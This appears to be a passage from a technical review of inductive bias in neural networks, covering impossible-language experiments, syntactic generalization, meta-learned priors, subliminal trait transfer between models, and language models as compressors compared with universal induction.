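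### Why diversity leads to generalization

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating between a memorizing predictor, which knows only the training tasks, and a generalizing one, which knows the distribution they came from. In simplified form, after $N$ training examples the log odds in favour of memorizing are

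$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} \approx N\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

$\Delta L$ is the reduction in loss per example from memorizing, in bits, and $\Delta K$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the memorizing predictor. The full formula adds a few parameters fitted to the transformer's behaviour.

The memorizing predictor must store every training task. In the regression experiment, storing $2^{14}$ tasks takes about 131,000 numbers, whereas ridge regression stores none of them. So as the number of tasks grows, $\Delta K$ rises, and $\Delta L$ falls because the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks more densely.

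Suppose memorizing saves 0.001 bits per example but takes 100,000 more bits to describe than generalizing. The odds between the two then reach 1 to 1 after 100 million examples. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra description, and if it also halves the saving, the odds take 400 million examples to reach 1 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before a network switches from generalizing to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks, and their experiments showed this. On their account, the threshold depends on how long training lasts, and a network can solve new tasks for a while and later lose the ability.

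Wurgaft and colleagues' model closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, on regression and on two other kinds of task. Its complexity penalty corresponds to the learner's prior and fits well with the preference for simple functions in random networks. But they chose the form of the penalty and fitted its strength, rather than deriving it from the architecture or from measurements of random weights. They also chose the two predictors in advance, which is much harder for a language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in human text.

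### Languages that people could not learn

Like the regression experiment, *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) changes the data to reveal a preference in the learner, but it uses text. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the constraints that all human languages seem to obey, for instance because its grammar depends on counting words. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and therefore can't teach us anything about human language.

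Kallini and colleagues made impossible versions of English by altering a corpus of about 100 million words, and trained a new GPT-2 model on each. Some versions shuffle the words of every sentence and others reverse them. In another group, a marker for the verb's number comes four words after the verb, as in "She water the plants by the S window". GPT-2 learned the unaltered or least altered versions most efficiently. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffles that reorder all sentences of a given length in the same way.

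A random shuffle, unlike the other kind, adds uncertainty that no learner can remove. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling a ten-word sentence at random can add up to about 22 bits to its loss. We would therefore expect even a perfect predictor to have a higher loss on this version.

A fixed shuffle adds no uncertainty, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it. A universal inductor's total loss would rise by at most about the length of a program that does the shuffling. If that program is 3,000 bits long, the increase over 100 million words is 0.00003 bits per word. GPT-2's loss rose by far more than this. The extra difficulty must therefore come from the architecture and the optimizer, which makes this a clear case of a real learner not behaving like a universal inductor. A transformer of this kind seems to rely on relations between nearby words,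 which a shuffle destroys.

Most of the criticism concerns a separate question, whether GPT-2's preferences resemble those of human learners. In a 2025 reply, Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues do not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases into which linguists divide a sentence. In the version with the displaced marker, the marker comes four words after the verb, while in the control it comes directly after the verb. GPT-2 may do better on the control only because a distance of zero words is easier to learn than a distance of four.

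Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argues that models learned several of the impossible languages easily, and that the difficult ones are simply more complex or more random. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports Kallini and colleagues, reporting that models learned impossible languages less efficiently in its experiments. These claims are compatible, since models can learn impossible languages less efficiently on average and still learn some of them easily.

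*Anything Goes?* (2025) tested this preference in other languages by training GPT-2 on real languages from several families and on altered, impossible versions of each. In most cases GPT-2 predicted the real language better than its altered versions, although in some languages the difference shrank when the alteration only shuffled nearby words. But it didn't predict all the real languages better than all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary between real and impossible languages. Each real language was about as hard to learn as its impossible versions, and the models often did better on an impossible version.

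If the learner's prior contained something like the constraints on human grammar, we would expect these results to show a boundary between real and impossible languages. GPT-2 seems instead to have a more general preference for patterns that are simple for a transformer to represent. English has many of these patterns, as do some impossible languages.

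## Experiments that keep the data and change the learner

If GPT-2 favours patterns that are simple for a transformer to represent, a different network trained on the same data should favour different ones. Researchers test this by training networks on data that fit two rules equally well, then giving them inputs on which the rules disagree. A network that consistently follows one rule does so because of how it learns, since the training data fit both.

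### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" One rule that works here is to move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front. Another is to move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. The results differ when the subject contains a clause of its own, as in this test sentence:

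"Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle."

To turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, the rule based on sentence structure gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the rule based on word order gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" The training data included such sentences only as statements to copy, never as questions. Chomsky had argued that children hardly ever hear the questions that would decide between the rules, yet all of them learn the structural one. He concluded that people must have an innate bias towards it.

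The networks processed one word at a time. They differed in their recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word, and in their attention, which gives the network access to the whole input while it produces its output. Attention can select input words by position or by content. The table shows how often the question began with the main verb's auxiliary, as the structural rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 networks with different random seeds.

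| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Simple networks were more likely to follow the structural rule with attention by content than with attention by position, while GRUs showed the opposite pattern. These differences would be hard to predict from test scores, since the eight networks that learned the task got between 77% and 100% of ordinary test sentences exactly right.

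GRUs and LSTMs are similar designs that people often treat as interchangeable. One difference is that a GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit, which makes counting easier. Counting words lets a network track their positions, which may make the word-order rule easier to learn. McCoy and colleagues tested this idea by adding the limit to LSTMs with attention by position, which raised their score from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from GRUs with the same kind of attention lowered their score from 78% to 54%.

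But networks that prefer the structural rule on this task don't necessarily prefer structural rules in general. In another task, the networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that uses the nearest noun produces "swim". Every network that processed words in sequence almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had preferred the structural rule for questions.

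Only one design followed sentence structure on both tasks. It combined words according to each sentence's grammatical tree and scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. This comparison also changes the data, because the network received the correct trees as part of its input. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave an ordinary GRU the same information as brackets in the text, and it scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense. The tree-based network also did badly when its trees all branched the same way regardless of grammar, so its success depended on both the correct trees and a design that used them.

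When the training data included examples that supported only one rule, sequential and tree-based networks both learned that rule, even if they otherwise preferred the other. Preferences also varied within a single architecture. Simple networks with attention by content scored from 17% to 90%, depending on the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the training examples.

### Depth and corpus compared

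Later studies repeated the question test with transformers. Petty and Frank found in 2021 that transformers trained only on the task also failed to follow sentence structure. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues found that some transformers followed it if they had first been pretrained on ordinary text. But pretraining may not always be necessary. Mészáros and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Murty and colleagues in which transformers learned to generalize by sentence structure after sufficiently long training.

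Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, then varied the network and the pretraining corpus in the same experiment. They pretrained transformers either on 5 million words of speech addressed to children or on 10 million words of Wikipedia, which contained a similar number of sentences. They then fine-tuned every network on the same 100,000 examples, which fitted both rules. The table shows how often the networks chose the correct auxiliary when the rules disagreed:

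| Layers in each half of the network | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

A two-layer model trained on child-directed speech scored about the same as an eight-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Switching the eight-layer model from Wikipedia to child-directed speech raised the score by 27 points, and going from two layers to eight on Wikipedia raised it by 38. Depth and corpus had effects of similar size here, though a different range of depths or pair of corpora could easily change that. Making the network wider did not reliably help. A much wider eight-layer model scored only 57% after training on child-directed speech and 26% after training on Wikipedia.

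Mueller and Linzen suggest that child-directed speech works well because it has a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences, or both. Pretraining on Simple Wikipedia supports this explanation, since it also led to structural generalization with less data. About 100 million words of it were enough for the networks to choose correctly more than half the time, compared with a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. The many questions parents ask children could also help explain why child-directed speech works well, but they would not explain this result, because Simple Wikipedia presumably contains about as few questions as the ordinary version.

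A small amount of child-directed speech did not help when Mueller and Linzen mixed it into a larger corpus. With 100 million words of Wikipedia, the eight-layer network scored 27%, and adding the 5 million words of child-directed speech left it at 20%, which is not a significant change. (The same architecture had scored 46% with only 10 million words of Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration once, so small differences between these scores don't mean much.)

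All these networks had the same fine-tuning data and quickly learned to answer ordinary test examples almost perfectly. But they began fine-tuning as different learners, partly because their pretraining corpora differed. Mueller and Linzen therefore count what a network learned in earlier training as part of its inductive bias.

### Prompts that already break a rule

English is so complicated that it can be hard to tell which rules a network has learned. Mészáros and colleagues instead used formal languages, each defined by two rules. Besides the language of a's followed by equally many b's, they tested networks on five others, again with prompts that had already broken one of the rules. The table shows how often the finished sequence still obeyed the other rule. The chance baseline is a predictor that gives every possible next symbol the same probability.

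| Rule the prompt breaks | Rule tested | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| b's before a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's before b's | As many a's as b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Parentheses pair up and nest | Brackets pair up and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
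| Parentheses pair up | Brackets pair up | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

No architecture was best on every language. The transformer did best on three and nearly tied with the LSTM on another, but it did badly on the two languages whose rule required an even number of a's. Even on ordinary prompts, it produced an even number of a's only 39% of the time in one of these languages and 16% in the other. It therefore scored low on rule-breaking prompts because it never learned the rule, rather than because it failed to extend a rule it had learned. Yet its test losses on these two languages, 0.277 and 0.039, were close to the LSTM's 0.276 and 0.037.

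Deciding whether a count is even is a form of the parity problem, which can be hard for gradient descent. The LSTM was also trained by gradient descent, but it learned the rule well. A recurrent network can solve this version by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it at every *a*. A transformer has no such memory to update from symbol to symbol, so the rule is less natural for it.

Mészáros and colleagues argue that an ideal learner using their version of the Solomonoff prior would learn simple rules first. Suppose it trains on sequences eight symbols long, so the only one in the language is aaaabbbb. Nine sequences have no a after a b, so a hypothesis with only the rule about order gives aaaabbbb a probability of 1/9, while the full description gives it 1. Each example therefore shifts the odds towards the full description by $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. If that description is 30 bits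 longer, it becomes more probable than the rule about order at the tenth example.

The transformer at first spread its probability roughly evenly over all 256 sequences of length eight, then concentrated it on those that obeyed the rule about order, and finally on the one that obeyed both rules. Mészáros and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

However, the rule about order also lowers the loss more. Spreading probability evenly over the 9 sequences that obey it gives a loss of 3.2 bits per sequence, compared with 6.1 bits for the 70 sequences that have equal numbers of a's and b's. So even a learner with no preference for simplicity might learn the rule about order first.

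Their account doesn't explain the differences between architectures either. On a given reference machine, a rule's shortest description has the same length whichever network is learning it. To predict that LSTMs extend one rule and transformers another, we would need a different measure of simplicity for each architecture. Mészáros and colleagues mention a step in this direction by Zhou and colleagues, who measure how simple a rule is for transformers by the length of a program in a language designed to reflect how transformers compute.

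### Choosing the initial weights

Researchers can also leave the architecture alone and choose the initial weights to give a network a particular bias. McCoy and Griffiths did this with an LSTM in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025).

They began with a Bayesian prior over formal languages, based on work by Yang and Piantadosi. It builds a definition of each language from basic operations, such as "one or more copies of AB", and gives more probability to languages that need fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths drew a language from this prior, made a temporary copy of the network, and trained the copy on some strings from the language. They then tested the copy on other strings and adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn better. They repeated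 this for 25,000 languages. If the copy takes a single training step, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original network's weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two steps. The expression in brackets is the copy after training. The procedure therefore looks for weights from which the network learns new languages well, even if it predicts them badly at the start. Researchers call this meta-learning.

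McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages kept out of this process. It learned from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian program, while a network with the same architecture but random initial weights needed about ten times as many. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same approach to give networks a bias that helps them learn concepts from few examples.

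Both LSTMs then trained on the same 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The network with chosen weights reached a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, a difference of about 0.006 bits per word. With half the corpus, the perplexities were 22.7 and 23.4, a difference of about 0.04 bits per word. The smaller gap on the full corpus is what we would expect if data gradually outweigh the learner's prior. The pattern was less regular for other sizes of network and corpus. The chosen weights barely helped large networks trained on very little English, possibly because those networks needed some English before they could benefit from a bias learned from tiny artificial languages.

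After training on the full corpus, the two networks still differed on kinds of sentences that are rare in ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths compared the probabilities the networks gave to grammatical and ungrammatical uses of the same words. Some test sentences piled up phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The network with chosen weights usually did better than the other as the number of phrases grew. Its perplexity on a sentence also fell more than the other network's when the same sentence had come just before. Both differences match operations in the formal languages, which could repeat a unit any number of times or copy one part of a string elsewhere. The network with chosen weights had no clear advantage on many other grammatical patterns.

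*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that this method doesn't give the network a Bayesian prior. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses, and it keeps counting against an implausible hypothesis however long the learner computes. Initial weights are a single starting point, and nothing in the loss keeps the network near it. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each formal language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network increasingly fitted its training strings at the expense of new ones on all 56 languages, though to very different degrees.

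They also object to the original test, which considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one language, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 of each letter, the network scored perfectly on that test, but it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 of each letter. The Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works for any length. With 100,000 examples, the network was still correct only up to 45 of each letter.

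One could reply that training for a limited number of steps keeps the network close to its initial weights, which acts somewhat like a prior favouring nearby solutions. Well and colleagues answer that Grant and colleagues showed this only for a type of linear regression, and that even if it held here, the resulting prior might not match the one McCoy and Griffiths started with.

The criticism is a convincing objection to treating the network as a substitute for the Bayesian program. But it doesn't explain away the differences between the two LSTMs, which had the same architecture and trained on the same English. In the broad sense of inductive bias, the initial weights and the number of passes through the data are both part of the learner. A separate dispute concerns what the English results imply for children. *Nature Communications* published the work as a model of rapid language learning,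 but the comment *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* argues that the simulations do not support that conclusion.

McCoy and Griffiths used the 25,000 formal languages as training data to choose the network's starting weights, so the languages were already part of the learner when it began to learn English. Similarly, an exact Bayesian learner's posterior after one set of data is its prior for the next, and it depends on the data but not on the procedure that delivers them. What a network carries from one stage to the next also depends on its architecture and on how it was trained. McCoy and Griffiths found that ordinary pretraining did not work well as a way to give the network the bias, and that meta-learning gave it to LSTMs more effectively than to transformers.

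### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the weights at the start of fine-tuning largely determined what a model learned. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student never received the instruction about the animal, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it could still name the teacher's far more often than before fine-tuning.

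A calculation suggests why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights, and suppose the teacher acquired its preference through a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in direction $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length 1. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta$$

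As *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever $\delta^{\top}\Delta$ is positive.

For a student that copies the teacher's outputs, there is a simple reason to expect a positive value. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, gives

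$$\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The inputs don't need to have anything to do with animals. The result is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs. If the student starts from other weights, its own $J$ is different and the first approximation no longer holds, so there is no general reason for its step to point along $\Delta$. (The calculation fits a teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning. It applies less directly to one that is only following an instruction.)

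Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, which seemed to confirm this explanation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the explanation more thoroughly with many small models, all from the Pythia family and with 160 million parameters. They trained control students in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference. In the table, a run counts as above the controls if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student. The last column gives the median increase among those runs.

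| What teacher and student share | Runs above all controls | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs without shared weights, but it is much weaker. Chance is unlikely to explain even the last row, where 5,010 runs were above all the controls and a statistical test put the 95th percentile under chance at 586. Sharing random initial weights helped in this family but not in another, OLMo, where the median increase was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same pretrained model, 2.1 when they shared only initial weights, and 3.4 when they shared only a pretraining corpus. In both families, transfer depended most on whether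 teacher and student had the same weights at the end of pretraining, when fine-tuning began. Those weights depend on both the random initialization and the pretraining text.

Other details of fine-tuning matter, although it isn't clear how much. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. They found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary in every case. Transfer can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13% without it. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

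The numbers themselves contain some information about the teacher. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher with a preference began its lists with each number. They then made artificial lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. These lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% as much in OLMo models.

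## Tests of text-trained models on sequences that are not text

Language models wrote the lists of numbers in the subliminal-learning experiments. Researchers have also tested text-trained models on sequences that no person or language model wrote, such as pixels, sound waves and the output of random programs. If pretraining taught a model only about text, it should do badly on these sequences, but if pretraining made it a universal inductor, it should do well on any sequence that a short program can generate.

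### Images and speech as strings of characters

In the best-known test, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (*Language Modeling Is Compression*, 2023) used language models with arithmetic coding to compress files, so a file's compressed size in bits was about equal to the model's total loss on it. Their largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on books, Wikipedia, other websites and code from GitHub.

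"Language Modeling Is Compression" used one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, all cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each image byte was the brightness of one pixel, and each speech byte was the height of the sound wave at one moment. The models only accept text, so the researchers turned the bytes into characters. A byte has 256 possible values, but ASCII, the basic character set for English, has only 128 characters. They therefore halved every value, gave the model the corresponding character, and stored the lost bit separately. Those stored bits alone take up 12.5% of the original size.

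The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The standard compressors could use the whole file, while the language models started over with each piece. The small transformer had trained only on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia.

| Compressor | Speech | Images | Wikipedia | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 36.4% | 70.7% | 32.3% | 100.0% |
| LZMA2 | 29.9% | 57.9% | 23.0% | 100.0% |
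| PNG | 32.2% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 100.0% |
| FLAC | 30.9% | 61.9% | 89.5% | 107.8% |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 228.2% | 215.8% | 17.0% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 23.1% | 53.4% | 8.9% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla (1 billion) | 24.9% | 62.2% | 11.3% | 108.8% |
| Chinchilla (7 billion) | 23.6% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 101.6% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 21.0% | 48.0% | 8.3% | 100.8% |

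The largest Chinchilla model compressed images better than PNG, an image format, and speech better than FLAC, an audio format. The paper's abstract gives the model's compressed sizes as 43.4% of the original for images and 16.4% for speech. Both figures are 4.6 percentage points lower than those in the table, possibly because some fixed overhead was counted differently.

These percentages exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a compressed file that included it would be about 140 times as large as the original. Excluding it is reasonable when testing the model's predictions, but, as with Wan and Mei's construction, it means the result isn't a short program for the data.

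Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test, so it had to learn the statistics of images and speech from each piece of data as it read. Compression improved over the course of a piece. Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the right half. The result was incoherent, though less noisy than one generated with gzip.

Suppose a 500-bit program predicts each pixel from the ones before it. By the dominance bound, a universal inductor would lose at most 500 bits more than this program on a 16,384-bit piece, or about 3% of the piece's size. The same limit would apply to every other program of that length or shorter. Chinchilla's results are compatible with this, but they show only that it beat two standard formats on average, which is much weaker than nearly matching every short program.

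Simpler abilities could explain the results. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can exploit this by keeping track of which characters follow which. Knowledge of text may also help. A model can learn numerical and alphabetical order from ordinary text, and ASCII lists digits and letters in those orders, so similar shades often become neighbouring digits or letters.

The small transformer compressed Wikipedia better than gzip did, but it expanded the images to more than twice their size. It needed about 17 bits to encode each byte of image data, while giving every byte value the same probability would have needed 8. A model can therefore learn to predict text fairly well and still do far worse than uniform guessing on other data.

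### Small models and better recordings

Chinchilla differed from the small transformer in both size and training data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with up to about 20 million parameters, on much more data. Each training set contained 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or a mixture of these, which the models read as raw bytes without conversion to characters. The researchers then had the models compress a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources not used in training, and added the model's size to the size of the compressed file.

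The models did well on kinds of data they had trained on. The best one compressed audio to 48.7% of its size, compared with 53.8% for FLAC, and text to 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for LZMA2. On images, the best result was 28.5%, better than PNG (42.6%) but worse than the newer JPEG-XL (26.0%). The models failed to beat the standard compressors on kinds of data they had not trained on.

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that training small models on one kind of data didn't help them compress another. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and the same amount of images or audio. The researchers conclude that they "do not observe the emergence of universal compression", but limit this to the model sizes and data they studied. They contrast their small models with large language models, which did transfer to images and audio.

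Size may be the main reason for this contrast, but there are other possible reasons. Chinchilla's training data included code and a wide range of websites, while the small models' text was mostly Wikipedia, with some books, patents, scientific papers and written tasks. The use of raw bytes may also have made transfer harder. The training text was encoded in UTF-8, which never uses 13 of the 256 byte values, including those of the brightest pixels. The missing byte values can't be the whole explanation, because the small transformer in the earlier study failed on input that contained only ASCII characters.

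*Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) re-examines the results on speech. Delétang and colleagues had reduced each sound sample to 8 bits, well below the quality of a compact disc. Long and colleagues used the same basic method with Llama 2 on recordings of 8, 16 and 24 bits. They also trained much smaller transformers, with 90 million parameters, on audio. The table shows four of their twelve comparisons, converted to compressed size as a percentage of the original.

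| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Transformer trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105% | 56% | 48% |
| Beethoven piano sonatas, 8-bit | 59% | 75% | 13% |
| Speech from audiobooks, 16-bit | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61% | 93% | 68% |

Llama 2 did worse than FLAC in every comparison except on spoken digits, where FLAC made the files slightly larger. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did little better, and often did worse. In a further set of tests, Long and colleagues found one more exception, 8-bit sound effects. They do not list 8-bit audiobook recordings as an exception, although Delétang and colleagues had found that Llama 2 beat FLAC on 8-bit speech from the same collection. The newer tests used shorter pieces of audio, which gave the model less to learn from and may explain some of the difference.

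The piano recordings show how much the right training data can help, but they are not a fair test of universal induction, since a universal inductor that started from scratch on each short piece would also have no prior information about pianos. FLAC is a better comparison because its basic method is simple. It predicts each sample from a weighted sum of a few earlier ones, then encodes the errors.

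On the 16-bit speech, Llama 2's disadvantage comes to about 570 bits per piece of 1,024 samples. A universal inductor might lose that much too before it gave most of its weight to a rule like FLAC's. On the 24-bit music, the disadvantage is nearly 8,000 bits per piece, or about a kilobyte. A program for FLAC's prediction method would probably fit into less than that, so here Llama 2 seems to fall short of what the dominance bound would guarantee. (This is a rough estimate, because FLAC's figure comes from longer stretches of audio.)

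### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

Photographs and recordings contain a lot of detail that no short program is likely to produce. In 2025, Wyeth tested text-trained models on sequences that do come from short programs. He adapted the random-program generator from *Learning Universal Predictors* to produce 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s, then measured how well GPT-2 models of several sizes predicted them without further training.

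The models received each sequence as digits separated by commas. Wyeth used only the probabilities they gave to 0 and 1 and rescaled these to add up to 1. In a quick check, writing the digits out as English words did not improve GPT-2's predictions.

He compared GPT-2 with a transformer trained on program outputs, and with context-tree weighting models fitted to 10,000 other sequences from the same generator. The transformer trained on program outputs had the lowest average loss, but GPT-2's was close, and all the transformers did much better than the context-tree models. Longer contexts hardly improved the context-tree models.

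Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently outperform smaller ones, although they had a slight advantage on long sequences. Wyeth suggests that the larger models may have a stronger bias that doesn't suit this task. Alternatively, they may be better at it but need more symbols before they treat the sequence correctly.

Wyeth set out to refute the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction in context. Poor results from GPT-2 would have left the idea with little support, but GPT-2 did reasonably well. Wyeth says it is still unclear whether the models approximate universal induction or do something else that happens to work on these sequences.

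He also lists several weaknesses of the experiment, which he completed in a week. He trained his own transformer for 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original work, so it may have been a weak baseline. Most of the sequences were short, which makes the results for later positions less reliable. He used the lengths of the programs to calculate a bound on the universal predictor's loss, but the bound was very loose. It was also not strictly comparable with the models' losses because of how the sequences ended.

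The sequences may also have been too easy. About 0.02% of the original generator's outputs were interesting. If the same share held for Wyeth's version, only about two of his 10,000 sequences would be interesting. A model could then do well on most of the others just by continuing repeated blocks, which it could learn to do from the many repetitions in ordinary text.

### Twenty-six models and 177,591 programs

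Nobody can compute the universal predictor, so Wyeth could compare GPT-2 only with substitutes for it. Zenil and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a list of 177,591, which is short enough for exact Bayesian calculations. Each program generates a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

A program's length in bits depends on how many digits are needed to specify it. Each of these digits takes $\log_2 3$ bits, or about 1.58, and a few more bits identify the type of program. The most complex type looks at the last two digits to determine the next. Specifying such a program takes nine digits for its table of rules and two for the start of the sequence, so its length is

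$$11 \log_2 3 + 3 \approx 20.43 \text{ bits.}$$

A program of length $\ell$ has prior weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, as in the Solomonoff prior. The last column of the table shows each type's share of the total weight.

| Type of program | Number | Bits per program | Share of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one digit | 3 | 3.58 | 30.5% |
| Repeats a block of 2 to 5 digits | 360 | 6.17 to 12.25 | 39.1% |
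| Next digit depends on the last one | 81 | 9.34 | 15.2% |
| Next digit depends on the last two | 177,147 | 20.43 | 15.2% |

As a standard of comparison, Zenil and colleagues used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. If $n_a$ of the first $n$ digits were $a$, the code gives $a$ a probability of

$$\frac{n_a + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + \tfrac{3}{2}}$$

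for the next position. The KT code ignores the order of the digits, so it never learns that 010101 alternates. But it doesn't do badly on random digits either, since it never becomes confident about a pattern that isn't there.

Under the dominance bound, a Bayesian mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 can lose at most $\log_2(1/0.10)$, or 3.32 bits, more than the code on any sequence. The researchers built such a mixture from their programs and the KT code, and its largest excess loss was 3.316 bits.

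They then tested 26 language-model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Some were base models, and others had been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. After 24 digits, each checkpoint had lost more than 3.32 bits relative to the KT code on the sequence where it did worst. The smallest of these losses was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128. A loss of 128 bits over 24 digits means that the model typically gave the actual next digit about one fortieth of the probability that the KT code gave it.

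Such a bound is a constant, so the excess should eventually stop growing in any model that has one. When the researchers extended the test to 256 digits, the excess did level off for the three models where it was smallest. It stayed between 6.7 and 8.3 bits for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, between 7.2 and 7.7 for a Qwen3 base model with 30 billion, and between 12.0 and 13.1 for a Ministral base model with 14 billion. For three others, the excess after $n$ digits kept growing, roughly as a power of $n$ with an exponent between 0.26 and 0.59. The excess grew more slowly than the sequence, so their excess loss per digit still fell.

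The 3.32-bit limit depends on choosing 0.10 as the KT code's weight. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could have the same kind of guarantee with a larger constant. The three models that levelled off behaved like mixtures that give the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. Even a real universal inductor might exceed the limit, because on most reference machines a program for the KT code would probably be longer than 3.32 bits.

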